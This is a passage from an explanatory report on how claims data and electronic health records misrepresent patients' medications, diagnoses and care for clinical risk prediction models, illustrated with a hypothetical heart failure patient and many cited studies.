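Cepeda and colleagues' data come from 2014 and 2015, and buying drugs without insurance has since become easier. In a 2023 survey of 2,077 Medicare beneficiaries, reported in the Commonwealth Fund's *Are Online Discount Websites Helping Medicare Beneficiaries*, about one in five had used a drug discount site in the past year. Customers can't combine those discounts with Medicare drug cover. The federal government launched its own discount site in February 2026, which listed just 43 drugs that month. Its prices also apply only to people who pay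 without insurance, according to KFF's *TrumpRx* (2026). However, Medicare has given patients a reason to use their insurance since 2025 by capping what they spend on covered drugs each year, because only purchases made through the drug plan count towards the cap.

Obesity drugs are the clearest case of prescriptions that bypass insurers. Eli Lilly said on its earnings call for the last quarter of 2025 that its self-pay vials of Zepbound made up one-third of new patient starts on any branded obesity medicine. *Non-Traditional Channels* (Greenwalt, Landsman and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who bought these vials directly stayed on treatment for an average of 141 days out of 180, compared with 155 for commercially insured people using the Zepbound pen. A model built on claims would treat the direct buyers as people who had never started treatment. Recent figures for the share of all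 prescriptions that bypass insurers are much harder to find.

Some medicines never generate an insurance claim. *Drug exposure misclassification in pharmacoepidemiology* lists over-the-counter drugs, samples and drugs prescribed for somebody else. Mrs Dunn could be taking ibuprofen for a sore knee, and her insurer would have no record of it. Ibuprofen makes the body retain fluid and can worsen heart failure. Most doses given in hospital, such as Mrs Dunn's intravenous doses in April, are also missing from claims because the hospital bills for the stay as a whole.

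### What the EHR's medication list gets wrong

An EHR's medication list starts from orders, so it includes drugs that the patient never collected. It also goes out of date. If Mrs Dunn was taking 20 mg of furosemide a day before March and nobody removed that order, her list now has it alongside the new 40 mg order, for a total of 60 mg a day. A drug that an outside cardiologist prescribed will be missing unless somebody asks her about it and types it in.

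It can be hard to tell which medication orders in an EHR are actual prescriptions. HealthExec's *JAMIA* describes how researchers at Kaiser Permanente Colorado, which both insures and treats its members, had to write an algorithm to identify the orders meant for dispensing. Few good figures exist on how many entries in a typical medication list are out of date, so a developer would do well to measure this locally before relying on the list.

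Many EHRs can now fetch dispensing records from pharmacies, so the two sources differ less than they once did. McPeek, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement of Completeness and Timeliness of Linked Electronic Health Record Pharmacy Data*, tested such a link at a Chicago cancer centre. They followed 1,446 patients with breast cancer after a first prescription for hormone-blocking tablets, which patients need to take for at least five years. The EHR eventually showed that 70% had filled the prescription within 90 days and 16% had not. It had no usable information for the other 14%.

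The main problem was that the EHR requested new data only when the patient had a visit, phone call or admission, partly because each request costs money. Pharmacies contributed little to the problem, since 98% of them took part in the link. By day 90, the EHR could have shown a fill for at most 837 patients. Of the other 609, 227 had not filled the prescription in time, 180 had filled it but the EHR had not yet retrieved the record, and 202 could have been in either group. A model that treated "no fill on file" as "not filled" would have been demonstrably right about only 37% of these 609 patients.

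### Prescriptions never filled

Measuring how often patients never start a prescribed medicine requires both claims and electronic health records. Claims alone can't distinguish a patient who didn't fill a prescription from one who was never given one. Most claims-based adherence research therefore includes only patients who filled a prescription at least once, which leaves out the least adherent group.

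Estimates of the share left unfilled vary a good deal:

- *Not obtaining a medication the first time it is prescribed*, a review of heart and circulation drugs, cites a 2019 pooled analysis of 31 studies that put the rate at 17%. It was 25% for cholesterol drugs and 10% for diabetes drugs.
- Bartelt, Stamp and colleagues (2025), in *Medication Adherence Patterns Differ by Drug Type and Payer*, used orders and dispensings for 5 million patients from 2022 to mid-2025. Among commercially insured patients, 15% had no fill within 30 days for statins or blood pressure drugs, and 22% had none for diabetes drugs. Among patients paying for themselves, the figures ran from 32% to 37%.
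- Prichett (2026), in *U.S. Medicine Use Climbs Amid Continued Affordability and Access Challenges*, gives 29% across brands and branded generics. For newly launched drugs, 65% of first-year prescriptions went unfilled. Insurers rejected 49%, and patients abandoned 17% after approval.

The last set of figures leaves out ordinary generics, which make up most American prescriptions, so the 29% figure doesn't apply to a drug like furosemide. The first two sets differ on diabetes drugs. The pooled studies found that patients were most likely to collect them, while Bartelt and colleagues found the reverse. Bartelt and colleagues counted patients who took more than 30 days to collect a drug as not having collected it, and insurers often refuse to cover the newer diabetes drugs, which are expensive. These factors may explain part of the difference. Their study also comes from Epic, the EHR developer,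 and uses data from Epic's own customers. If cash purchases are recorded less reliably in the EHR, missing data could account for some of the gap for self-paying patients.

For a risk model, the reason a prescription went unfilled matters as much as how often prescriptions go unfilled. An order with no matching fill looks the same whether the insurer refused the drug or the patient felt better and didn't collect it. The first patient may be sicker than average and untreated, while the second may be at low risk.

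### Cancer drugs in claims and charts

Cancer treatment is hard to track through claims because patients receive some drugs by infusion in a clinic and take others as pills at home. *Assessing the Completeness of Oncology Treatment Data from Administrative Claims*, presented by Kapilivsky, Roth and colleagues in May 2025, compared claims with clinical data for 6,487 people with stage 4 lung adenocarcinoma, a common lung cancer that had spread. Six of the eight authors work for Tempus AI, which supplied the clinical data and has a commercial interest in showing that linked data are useful.

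The reference standard was each patient's treatment history, abstracted from the EHR. The researchers looked for claims for the same drug between the recorded start and end of treatment. Here, sensitivity is the share of treatment that the claims captured, and PPV is the share of claims that matched a treatment in the EHR. The ranges below run from the worst-captured drug to the best, across 13 infusions and three pills.

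| | Closed claims | Open claims |
|---|---|---|
| Infusions, sensitivity | 76.5–95.3% | 32.4–54.8% |
| Infusions, PPV | 79.1–98.3% | 61.5–99.1% |
| Pills, sensitivity | 50.0–76.2% | 14.3–34.1% |
| Pills, PPV | 84.5–94.2% | 91.8–96.8% |

A claim for a cancer drug is usually good evidence that the patient received it, but a missing claim is weak evidence that they didn't, especially for pills and in open claims. Claims probably capture infusions more reliably because clinics bill for them on separate lines with their own drug codes. Timing was less exact. In closed claims, 45.5% to 82.5% of infusion start dates matched to the day, and 27.6% to 65.9% of pill start dates matched to within a week.

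The sensitivity figures may be too high. As Kapilivsky and colleagues describe their method, every matching claim counts as a hit, but a treatment with no matching claim counts as a single miss. If five treatments had ten matching claims each and another five had none, the method would count 50 hits and five misses, a sensitivity of 91%, even though the claims missed half the treatments. They also excluded claims dated before the first or after the last treatment in the chart, which would be the most likely to show care at other hospitals.

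### Whether adherence improves a prediction

The little evidence available suggests that a model's predictions improve slightly when its data show which patients are skipping their medicines.

The most direct test used linked claims and EHR data from 2012 and 2013 for 70,054 members of HealthPartners, a Minnesota organisation that both insures and treats people. Researchers predicted who would be hospitalised the following year. They started with three base models of increasing detail and tested three additional measures, which were the medication possession ratio (MPR), the share of prescriptions filled within 30 days, and a score for the complexity of the patient's drug regimen. With claims data, a model using only age and sex had an AUC of 0.605. The fill rate raised it to 0.608, and regimen complexity raised it to 0.656. MPR also improved the simpler models. All three measures added very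 little once the base model included a detailed risk score built from diagnoses. Neither MPR nor the fill rate explained more than about one extra percentage point of the variation in the following year's costs with any of the base models.

Regimen complexity, the most useful of the three, is closer to a measure of how sick patients are than of adherence. A patient with nine drugs on four schedules is usually sicker than a patient with one drug, and she scores higher whether or not she takes them. A plain count of drugs worked better still, and it improved even the most detailed model. Most of the predictive value of medication data here therefore seems to come from which drugs people have, and how many, rather than from how faithfully they refill them.

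The members in this test had an average age of 38, none was over 65, and only about 4% were hospitalised in 2012, so the test provides little evidence about patients like Mrs Dunn, for whom missing a few diuretic doses can lead to an ambulance call. The measures were also noisy. The average 30-day fill rate for the same people fell from 81% in one year to 72% in the next, and the researchers suspected that mismatched drug codes in the EHR and the claims had distorted it.

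Other studies link adherence to later costs but don't test whether adherence data improves a model. In *Medication Adherence Star Ratings Measures, Health Care Resource Utilization, and Cost* (2024), members of private Medicare plans who missed adherence targets used more care and cost more. The direction of the link can also depend on a patient's overall risk. Milliman, a consultancy, studied more than 2.5 million commercially insured patients and found that, for diabetes and high cholesterol, adherent patients cost more than non-adherent ones when their overall risk score was below 10 and less when it was above 10. A model that gives adherence one fixed weight would average these opposite effects and could find almost no effect, so letting the weight vary with overall risk might reveal more.

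A hospital without refill data can try to predict adherence from the rest of the EHR. In a group of Medicare patients with linked records, claims data identified those with the worst refill pattern with an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.72 for EHR data. *Statin adherence among patients with hypertension in Swedish primary health care*, published in June 2026, used machine learning to predict whether patients would have a PDC above 80%, and its model reached an AUC of 0.63 on patients not used in training. At that level, a model would often rank a patient who goes on to refill regularly below one who doesn't, so its predictions are a poor replacement for refill dates.

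## Diagnosis codes, clinical notes and billing incentives

Refill records show which medicines a patient collects, but a model built on claims identifies the patient's illnesses mainly from diagnosis codes. A diagnosis code on a claim means that someone billed a service under that diagnosis, but the patient may not have the disease.

When Mrs Dunn arrives at the emergency department breathless, the physician might suspect a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) and order a CT scan, which finds no clot. Under US coding rules, physicians should code the symptom when they only suspect a diagnosis, so the claim should list breathlessness. But if the physician picks the embolism code to order the scan and nobody corrects it, her claims will show an embolism she didn't have.

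Kang, Tseng and Wei (2026), in *Validating ICD code case definitions for condition case ascertainment in multimorbidity measurement*, compared diagnosis codes with patients' charts at the University of California, Los Angeles. A quarter of the charts they reviewed for osteoporosis did not support the code. Doctors had often entered it when they ordered a test for the disease, or when the result was borderline. Some patients had a substance use code because a drug screen had detected amphetamine they were taking on prescription for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

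### Errors per 1,000 patients

The sensitivity of a code is the share of people with the disease who have the code. Its specificity is the share of people without the disease who don't have the code. In a group of 1,000 patients, a disease with a prevalence of 5% affects 50. If sensitivity is 70%, 35 of the 50 have the code and 15 don't. If specificity is 98%, 2% of the other 950 patients, or 19 people, have the code by mistake. Of the 54 patients with the code, 35 have the disease, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is 65%.

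The PPV is this low because people without the disease outnumber people with it by 19 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many false positives. The same code's PPV rises with prevalence, from 26% at a prevalence of 1% to 90% at 20%. A code that works well in a heart clinic may therefore be unreliable across an insurer's whole membership.

These errors make the disease look less dangerous than it is. Suppose the disease raises the yearly risk of a hospital stay from 5% to 20%. The 54 patients with the code have an average risk of about 15%, because 19 of them don't have the disease. The 946 without the code have an average risk slightly above 5%. A model trained on these codes would estimate that the disease multiplies the risk by 2.8 instead of 4. It would also give the 15 missed patients a risk of about 5% instead of 20%.

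Codes for dementia have a similar error pattern. *Performance of ICD10 Code-Based Dementia Case Definition* (Gianattasio, Steffan and colleagues, 2026) compared Medicare claims with classifications from a national survey and found a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 97%. People whose dementia the claims missed were younger and healthier than those the claims identified. A model trained on the claims would therefore learn the risks of dementia from the sicker patients and could overestimate the risk for someone who gets the code early.

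### Requiring more than one code

Researchers often try to remove false positives by requiring more evidence. Kang and colleagues note that for 24 of 30 chronic conditions, the Chronic Conditions Data Warehouse requires one inpatient code or two outpatient codes within two years. Patients who have the disease will usually return for care, whereas a code recorded for a test that came back normal is unlikely to appear again. If such a rule cut sensitivity in the worked example to 50% and raised specificity to 99.5%, there would be 25 true positives and about five false ones. The PPV would rise from 65% to 84%, but the rule would miss 10 more patients with the disease.

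In two recent studies, requiring more than one diagnosis code raised the PPV but lowered sensitivity, to different degrees. *Case Ascertainment in Pediatric Heart Failure* covered 378 clinic patients. A single coded visit identified 94% of those with heart failure, with a specificity of 89%. Requiring more than one coded visit raised specificity to 97% and the PPV from under 70% to 84%, but lowered sensitivity to 69%. For influenza, *Computable Phenotypes for Respiratory Viral Infections* found that requiring a second code raised the PPV from 69.7% to 78.1% but also lowered sensitivity.

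Requiring a second code helped much less at UCLA. The average PPV across 23 conditions rose from 90% to 94%, while the rule excluded an average of 38% of the patients with a code. PPV rose most for substance use disorders, from 75% to 100%, but the rule excluded 52% of the patients with such a code. PPV for osteoporosis stayed at 75%. Kang and colleagues reviewed only 20 charts for each rule and condition, so a single chart could move a PPV by five percentage points, and the averages are more reliable than the figures for any one condition.

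A second code also takes time to appear, and someone who seldom sees a doctor may never get one. Even a first code can be late or missing. In *Diagnostic accuracy of the international classification of disease “I26” code*, weekly downloads of hospital codes identified 51% of 442 patients with a pulmonary embolism, and monthly downloads identified 57%. Developers can give a model the number of codes, their dates and whether they came from a hospital stay, so they don't need a fixed rule for its inputs. Training then determines how much weight a single outpatient code gets. A fixed rule is more useful for defining the disease that the model is meant to predict.

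### The clinical detail behind a code

A correct code can still omit most of what a doctor would want to know. Mrs Dunn's claims list chronic systolic heart failure but not her ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat. Hers is 30%, but a patient at 40% could have the same code. Many other claims use an unspecified heart failure code, which doesn't distinguish a weak heart from a stiff one that squeezes normally.

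Researchers sometimes use the rest of the claims to estimate whether a patient's ejection fraction is reduced or preserved. *County-Level Variation in Triple Guideline-Directed Medical Therapy in Heart Failure* did this for Medicare patients with a 35-predictor model. The model classified 82% of patients correctly, and its PPV for reduced ejection fraction was 73%. *Recorded Adoption of SGLT2 Inhibitors from 2022 to 2025* used EHR data from a Jordanian public hospital to identify patients with reduced ejection fraction, with a PPV of 95% and a sensitivity of 92%. A higher PPV is expected with EHR data, although the two studies covered very different patients.

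Cancer codes identify the organ and whether the cancer has spread to distant sites, but a small breast tumour and a large one can have the same code. There are codes for smoking, but clinicians often have little reason to bill them. Coding rules also discourage listing a symptom that a coded diagnosis explains, so a claim that lists Mrs Dunn's heart failure leaves out her breathlessness. Her doctor's explanation of why she got worse would appear only in the note.

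Function and cognition are especially hard to recover from these records. Mild cognitive impairment is a decline in memory or thinking that still leaves a person independent. Kim, McConeghy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring mild cognitive impairment using routinely collected health‐care data*, explain that diagnosing it requires cognitive testing, evidence of how the person manages daily life, and the exclusion of dementia. Claims generally lack the test results and the evidence about daily life. In one comparison they review, Medicare diagnosis codes identified only 3% of people whose assessments showed impairment short of dementia. An EHR may contain the missing information, but often in free text or a scanned document.

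### Two attempts to predict without the detail

Rheumatoid arthritis is a good test of whether claims can make up for missing detail, because doctors score how active the disease is. The DAS28 score combines the number of swollen and tender joints, a blood marker of inflammation and the patient's own rating. In *Models solely using claims-based administrative data are poor predictors of rheumatoid arthritis*, Sauer, Teng and colleagues (2017) tried to predict DAS28 for 1,582 US veterans. They used only the kinds of data found in claims, including which laboratory tests each patient had.

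Clinical experts proposed 253 variables, and the researchers also tried a much larger set built from standard groupings of codes. All three models explained about 22% of the variation in disease activity. They classified about 40% of patients correctly as being in remission or having low, moderate or high activity. Because their predictions clustered in the middle, they identified almost nobody in remission and only about one in ten patients with high activity. The reported error rates imply that about 40% of the veterans had moderate activity, so labeling every patient moderate would have been right about as often.

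The test favored claims in one respect, because the models could use drugs that patients started in the two weeks after their joints were scored. A new drug was a consistent sign of active disease, but a model making a prediction on the day of the visit wouldn't have that information. The sample was 90% male, unlike the overall population of people with the disease, but that is unlikely to explain such a weak result.

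*Predicting Atrial Fibrillation Ablation Outcomes* (Liu, Oloko-Oba and colleagues, 2025) used insurance claims to predict whether ablation would succeed in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Ablation scars small areas of heart tissue to stop the irregular rhythm. The study covered 14,521 people in MarketScan, a commercial claims database, who had private Medicare plans or insurance that supplements Medicare. The model used two years of diagnosis codes, along with demographic data and two summary scores of other illnesses. Success meant no recurrence or repeat ablation between 6 and 12 months after the procedure, and 54% of patients met that definition.

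The best model had an AUC of 0.528 for the whole group and 0.544 for patients treated after the switch to ICD-10, barely better than guessing. Simple clinical risk scores from the same claims did no better than chance. Liu and colleagues judged the models not good enough for clinical decisions and suggested using them to monitor quality across health systems, which also seems optimistic at this level of accuracy. They point out that their data lacked the size of the left atrium, the ejection fraction, details of heart rhythm drugs and the surgeon's technique.

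Missing clinical detail is probably only part of the explanation. The researchers also left out pharmacy claims and shortened each diagnosis code to its first three digits, which merges all types of heart failure. The outcome was unreliable too. A doctor might bill a routine check-up under the old atrial fibrillation code, which would count as a failure, and a recurrence without symptoms would count as a success. Earlier models with clinical data mostly reached AUCs of only 0.55 to 0.65, so the outcome is hard to predict from any source.

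### Extracting detail from notes

Language models can now turn free text into variables for a risk model. Kim and colleagues review a 2025 study by Leng in which a language model read the notes of 814 Medicare beneficiaries and classified each person as cognitively unimpaired, mildly impaired or demented. Its agreement with clinicians' judgements was 0.95, where 1 is perfect. This is a large improvement over diagnosis codes, which almost entirely miss mild impairment.

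But even a model that reads notes accurately can't find memory problems that no clinician noticed or wrote down. An older model in the same review, which combined symptoms mentioned in notes with social and demographic data, found only 2% of people whose cognitive test scores indicated mild impairment. Its AUC was 0.67, so a lower cut-off would have found more of them, with more false alarms. A better language model could also extract more from the same notes.

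Clinical notes and diagnosis codes work best together. *Electronic Health Record–Based Phenotyping for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* tested them at two US hospital systems, Vanderbilt and Mass General Brigham.

| How the patient was identified | PPV, Vanderbilt | PPV, Mass General Brigham |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis codes | 73% | 64% |
| Notes only | 71% | 51% |
| Codes and notes together | 84% | 91% |
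| Either codes or notes | 72% | 58% |

At Mass General Brigham, accepting either diagnosis codes or clinical notes as evidence nearly doubled the number of patients identified, from 725 to 1,379, but about half of those found only through notes didn't have the disorder. Requiring both sources left 335 patients. As when deciding whether to require a second diagnosis code, a developer has to choose between finding more patients and being surer of each one.

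Text extraction also introduces errors. A doctor may write that a patient denies chest pain or that her mother had a stroke, and software that ignores context would record both problems as hers. Vaccaro, Nili and colleagues (2025), in *Economic Burden Associated with Negative Symptoms Identified Through Natural Language Processing*, used keywords and rules to find symptoms such as loss of motivation in the notes of people with schizophrenia. They filtered out negated statements and family history. The software's findings were nearly always correct, but its sensitivity ranged from 67% to 86%, depending on the symptom. Because the software missed some symptoms and doctors don't routinely assess them, the true share of patients affected is probably well above the 18.9% that the researchers found.

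Some mistakes at the Jordanian hospital came from outdated notes that still described a weak heart after the patient's ejection fraction had recovered. Sicker patients also have longer notes, which give software more chances to find any given problem. A model may therefore partly learn how much staff wrote about a patient. If a hospital changes its note templates or its language model, the extracted variables can change even if the patients stay the same.

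### Diagnoses that raise payments

Insurers search notes too, because an extra diagnosis can bring in money in Medicare Advantage, Medicare's private managed-care program. The program covered 55% of eligible people in 2025. Risk adjustment pays plans more for members with costly diagnoses, which rewards plans for recording more of those diagnoses. Doctors in traditional Medicare need only the codes that justify the service they are billing.

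KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026) gives the example of a 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure. His plan receives $10,943 a year for him. If the plan searches his records and finds that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity, the payment rises to $12,911, although his health and care have not changed.

This search is called a chart review, and insurers sometimes use AI to do it. Insurers also add diagnoses through health risk assessments, which can record a disease even if the member wasn't treated for it that year. KFF found that chart reviews raised payments for one in six members. Arnold Ventures (2026), a philanthropy that funds health policy research, cites official findings that chart reviews and risk assessments account for about half of the difference in coding between Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare.

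Many of the added diagnoses are real, and more thorough coding can help a prediction model because ordinary claims miss so many cases. Measured accuracy depends heavily on which codes an auditor checks. HHS OIG's *CMS Potentially Overpaid Medicare Advantage Organizations $462 Million*, an audit by the US health department's inspector general, examined 97 members with an acute stroke code from a physician but no matching hospital record. The medical records supported none of the codes. By contrast, Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *External audit of UnitedHealth senior home visits finds most diagnoses supported*, reports the insurer's statement that medical records supported almost 97% of the diagnoses from its home visits. The inspector general chose codes that were likely to be wrong, while the home visits covered a much wider range. An accurate diagnosis can also be of little use for predicting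 a patient's risk if the disease is mild enough to need no treatment.

Most of the unsupported stroke codes should have been codes for a history of stroke, according to WilmerHale's *OIG Audit of Humana Medicare Advantage Contract Underscores Continued Scrutiny* (2025), a law firm's summary of earlier audits. The inspector general has investigated the same mistake in traditional Medicare, where doctors have no comparable payment incentive, so careless coding probably plays a part. Developers can use the auditors' checks in their models. A model could treat an acute stroke code without a hospital claim as a past stroke, and give less weight to a code for active cancer if the patient has had no surgery, radiation or chemotherapy within six months.

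### How large the coding difference is

Coding intensity is the extent to which Medicare Advantage members have higher risk scores than similar people in traditional Medicare because of how their diagnoses are recorded. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, produces the official estimates. CMS tried to reduce the difference with V28, a version of its risk adjustment formula that it phased in between 2024 and 2026. V28 dropped some diagnoses that Medicare Advantage plans recorded unusually often and limited the payment for others.

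Johnson (2026), in *Medicare Advantage coding intensity during the first year*, calculated 2024 risk scores for the same people under V28 and its predecessor, V24. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) gives estimates for the formulas CMS actually used for payment. By law, CMS cuts every plan's risk scores by at least 5.9%, so the estimates depend on whether they include that cut.

| Estimate | Scores above similar people in traditional Medicare |
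|---|---|
| 2024 under V24, before the cut (Johnson) | 18% |
| 2024 under V28, before the cut (Johnson) | 9% |
| 2024 as paid, before the cut (MedPAC) | 14% |
| 2026 projection, before the cut (MedPAC) | 10% |
| 2026 projection, after the cut (MedPAC) | 4%, worth $22 billion |

CMS staff produced a lower estimate, according to KFF: if V28 had already been in force in 2022, scores that year would have been 1.5% to 2% too high after the cut. That is compatible with MedPAC's 4% for 2026, because coding intensity tends to grow over time. MedPAC's method adjusts for age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and living in an institution, then attributes the remaining difference in scores to coding. If Medicare Advantage members were sicker than similar people in traditional Medicare, the method would wrongly count their extra illness as coding.

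Coding intensity also varies widely between insurers. In 2024, eight organisations had scores more than 20% above traditional Medicare, while 16% of members were in plans whose coding intensity was below the level assumed in CMS's cut.

### When payment rules change

A model trained on these data can predict higher risk for some patients simply because their conditions were coded more thoroughly. If two equally healthy people belong to different plans and one plan reviews charts more aggressively, that plan's member will have more recorded diagnoses and a higher predicted risk. An organisation that uses the model to decide who is offered extra nursing support could then choose more thoroughly coded patients over sicker ones.

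Changes in payment rules can also make a model less accurate. Suppose 200 of a plan's 1,000 members have a code for vascular disease. Eighty have severe disease and a 25% risk of a hospital stay, and 120 have mild disease and a 10% risk. The other 800 members have an 8% risk. A model trained on these codes predicts a risk of 16% for people with the code and 8% for everyone else. Then Medicare stops paying extra for mild disease, the plan stops looking for it, and 100 of the members with mild disease no longer have the code, although nobody's health has changed. The 100 people who still have the code have an average risk of 22%, but the model still predicts 16%. Across the whole plan, it predicts that 88 members will have a hospital stay, when 96 will.

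V28 removed payment for some vascular disease codes. Johnson cautions that coding intensity may change as plans adapt, but it is too early to know by how much. In Johnson's figures, the same people with the same codes have different scores under V24 and V28, which is a more immediate problem for models that use Medicare's risk score as an input. Developers can avoid it by using the original codes or recalculating every year's scores with one version of the formula.

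Starting in 2027, CMS will exclude chart-review diagnoses that plans can't link to a specific visit, except for members who switch from one insurer to another (*2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement*, 2026). Plans may stop submitting these diagnoses or, as KFF suggests, put more effort into linking them to visits. Either response would change the data that models receive. CMS also expects average risk scores to rise by 2.5% in 2027 because of the underlying coding trend, so a model's calibration could drift even without new rules.

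Codes can also change meaning for reasons unrelated to payment. *Computable Phenotypes for Respiratory Viral Infections* found that during the COVID-19 pandemic, the use of codes for the older human coronaviruses, which mostly cause colds, rose above all previous peaks without any positive tests for those viruses. Clinicians were probably using the codes for COVID-19.

### Billing codes inside the EHR

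Using EHR data instead of claims doesn't remove these problems, because many EHR diagnosis fields are also used for billing. The errors that Kang and colleagues found at UCLA were in EHR data. They note that many EHRs, including Epic's, require a diagnosis for every order, which encourages doctors to enter a disease before they have confirmed it. Sometimes there is also no suitable code. For example, the coding system has no specific code for osteopenia, a milder loss of bone density, so a doctor may choose osteoporosis as the closest match.

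The advantage of the EHR is that a developer can often check the diagnosis against other parts of the record. A bone density result can distinguish osteoporosis from osteopenia, and an ultrasound report can confirm Mrs Dunn's type of heart failure. These checks are possible only when the result is in the same EHR as the diagnosis.

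## Which care each source records, and what linking them recovers

An ultrasound report can correct a wrong diagnosis code only if the same EHR contains both, and many American patients get much of their care from providers that use other EHRs. A gap in a patient's EHR may therefore mean that she was well or that she was treated elsewhere, possibly in intensive care. A gap in insurance claims is easier to interpret. If it falls within her enrolment window, the dates between which the insurer covers her, it usually means that she had no billed care.

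### How an outside admission can look like good health

Suppose a health system trains a model on 1,000 of its patients with heart failure. In the past year, 200 of them went into hospital. These 200 have a 30% risk of admission next year, compared with 10% for the other 800. Half of the 200 went to a rival hospital, so the health system's EHR shows an admission for only 100 patients. The 900 without a recorded admission include the 100 who went to the rival, which raises the group's average risk from 10% to about 12%.

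The model therefore assigns a 12% risk to a patient with no recorded admission. It would do so even if the developer could observe every later admission, which a single EHR rarely allows. If the ambulance had taken Mrs Dunn to the rival hospital, the model would have given her a risk of 12% instead of 30%. With claims, the same model would have correctly grouped her with the patients who had been admitted.

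The error could be larger in practice, because the EHR would also lack the other inputs that should have raised her score, namely her high BNP, her low oxygen reading and any new prescriptions from the stay.

### How much one health system records

*Assessing the quality of electronic health record data* (Lee, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured these gaps at University of Florida Health, which has 12 hospitals and hundreds of clinics. The study linked the health system's EHR to Medicare claims for people aged 65 and over with type 2 diabetes, an average of 12,895 patients a year from 2013 to 2020. The table shows how much of what the study found in the claims was also in the EHR.

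| Recorded in Medicare claims | Also in the EHR |
|---|---|
| All encounters | 38.3% |
| Hospital stays | 41.8% |
| Outpatient visits | 37.3% |
| Deaths | 68.2% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 65.8% |
| High blood pressure | 78.4% |
| Heart failure | 44.7% |
| Alzheimer's disease and related dementias | 34.1% |
| Use of glucose-lowering drugs, by class | 53.7–63.4% |
| Having an HbA1c test | 53.6% |

Everyone in the study had diabetes according to the claims, but in an average year the EHR had no diabetes code for about a third of them. The EHR's coverage of some diseases improved over time. For heart failure, it rose from 29% in 2013 to 54% in 2020, although the share of encounters in the EHR rose only from 36% to 42%.

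When the EHR did record a long-term condition, the claims usually recorded it too, in 96% of cases for heart failure and 99% for high blood pressure. But the EHR did not reliably show when a disease began. The researchers counted a diagnosis as new if the patient had no record of it for a set period beforehand. Claims confirmed only 8% of the apparently new cases of high blood pressure in the EHR, 38% of those of heart failure, and 34% of the apparently new users of metformin. Many of these patients had probably had the disease or taken the drug for years and were new only to this health system. A model that treats a recent diagnosis as a warning sign, or uses the time since diagnosis, would be using the wrong dates for these patients.

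The study's design favours claims because it used Medicare claims as the reference. It could detect diseases missing from the EHR but not diseases missing from the claims, and the linked data automatically scored 100% for completeness on everything that claims contain. Some of the missing encounters may also reflect differences in how the two sources count them. Mrs Dunn's single admission in April, for example, produced four claims. Lee and colleagues linked records by patient rather than by visit, so they couldn't distinguish these counting differences from care that patients received elsewhere.

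Only the EHR contained HbA1c values and BMI, and it had BMI for 82% of patients. Linking the two sources can't recover every HbA1c value. For 46% of tested patients, it shows that an HbA1c test was done, but the result is in another provider's EHR or a laboratory's files.

The figures come from one academic health system, and the researchers didn't limit the study to its regular patients. A clinic that provides most of its patients' care would record its own visits more completely, but it can still miss hospital care. Tu and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of Electronic Medical Record Administrative Data Linked Database (EMRALD)*, studied 54 family doctors in Ontario, where one public insurer covers everyone. The doctors' records contained 94% of visits to their own clinics, but within 30 days of discharge, the clinics had a record of only 58.5% of hospital stays. The data are from 2008,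 and electronic communication has improved since, but the study shows that having a single insurer doesn't by itself give doctors a complete record.

### What missing care does to risk scores

EHR continuity is the share of a patient's care that one EHR captures. In *The impact of electronic health record discontinuity on prediction modeling*, Kar, Bessette and colleagues (2023) tested how continuity affects prediction models. They linked EHRs from two Massachusetts networks to Medicare claims for people aged 65 or over who had cardiovascular conditions or took related drugs. They trained models on 180,950 patients in one network and tested them on 103,061 in the other.

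An existing algorithm estimated each patient's continuity from signs of regular primary care, such as screening tests and repeat visits to the same doctor. The researchers then built separate models for the 20% of patients with the highest estimated continuity and for everyone else. In the second network, the models for high-continuity patients had higher AUCs for all three outcomes:

- 0.849 against 0.743 for death within a year
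- 0.802 against 0.659 for a heart attack or stroke
- 0.635 against 0.567 for major bleeding

Kar and colleagues blame missing codes. If another provider diagnosed a patient's atrial fibrillation, for example, the model would treat the condition as absent. They tried five modelling methods and found them all about equally vulnerable.

The researchers tested each model on patients with the same level of continuity as those it was trained on, so some of the difference must come from giving a trained model an incomplete history rather than from training it on poor data. The two groups also differed in health. In the second network, 9.1% of low-continuity patients died within a year, compared with 4.5% of high-continuity patients. The patients whose records were most likely to have gaps were therefore at higher risk, so treating those gaps as a sign of good health would be especially dangerous.

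Standard clinical risk scores have the same problem. Jin, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of longitudinal data-completeness of electronic health record data*, calculated four scores from the EHR alone and again from linked data, then counted the patients whose two results differed by at least two categories. A later study, *The Impact of Longitudinal Data-Completeness of Electronic Health Record Data* (2023), tested how well the EHR-only scores predicted outcomes in a North Carolina network. The table combines results from both studies.

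| Score and predicted outcome | At least two categories out: low continuity | At least two categories out: high continuity | AUC: lowest quarter of continuity | AUC: highest quarter of continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined comorbidity score, death | 37% | 16% | 0.583 | 0.739 |
| Claims-based frailty index, death | 10% | 2% | 0.539 | 0.647 |
| CHA₂DS₂-VASc, stroke | 55% | 16% | 0.556 | 0.637 |
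| HAS-BLED, bleeding | 55% | 12% | 0.517 | 0.556 |

Doctors use the CHA₂DS₂-VASc score to help decide which patients with atrial fibrillation need a blood thinner. It adds points for age, sex and conditions such as heart failure, diabetes and earlier stroke. If a patient's stroke and diabetes are recorded only outside the EHR, the score is three points too low, enough to change the treatment decision. Among the quarter of patients with the highest continuity of care in the EHR, scores from the EHR alone predicted outcomes about as well as scores from linked EHR and claims data.

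### Choosing patients with fuller records

A developer without claims could limit training to patients whose EHRs seem reasonably complete. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model*, tried to establish how complete an EHR needs to be. Their measure averages the percentage of outpatient visits in the claims that also appear in the EHR and the same percentage for hospital stays. If Mrs Dunn's claims showed ten outpatient visits and two hospital stays, and an EHR had four of the visits and one of the stays, her score would be 45%, the average of 40% and 50%. For a patient with no hospital stays, the measure uses outpatient visits alone.

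Among Florida Medicaid patients, the average score was 20%, and 92% of patients scored below 50%. The researchers had excluded everyone who scored zero, so the average for all patients would be lower. In a group of commercially insured patients in Louisiana, the average was 31%.

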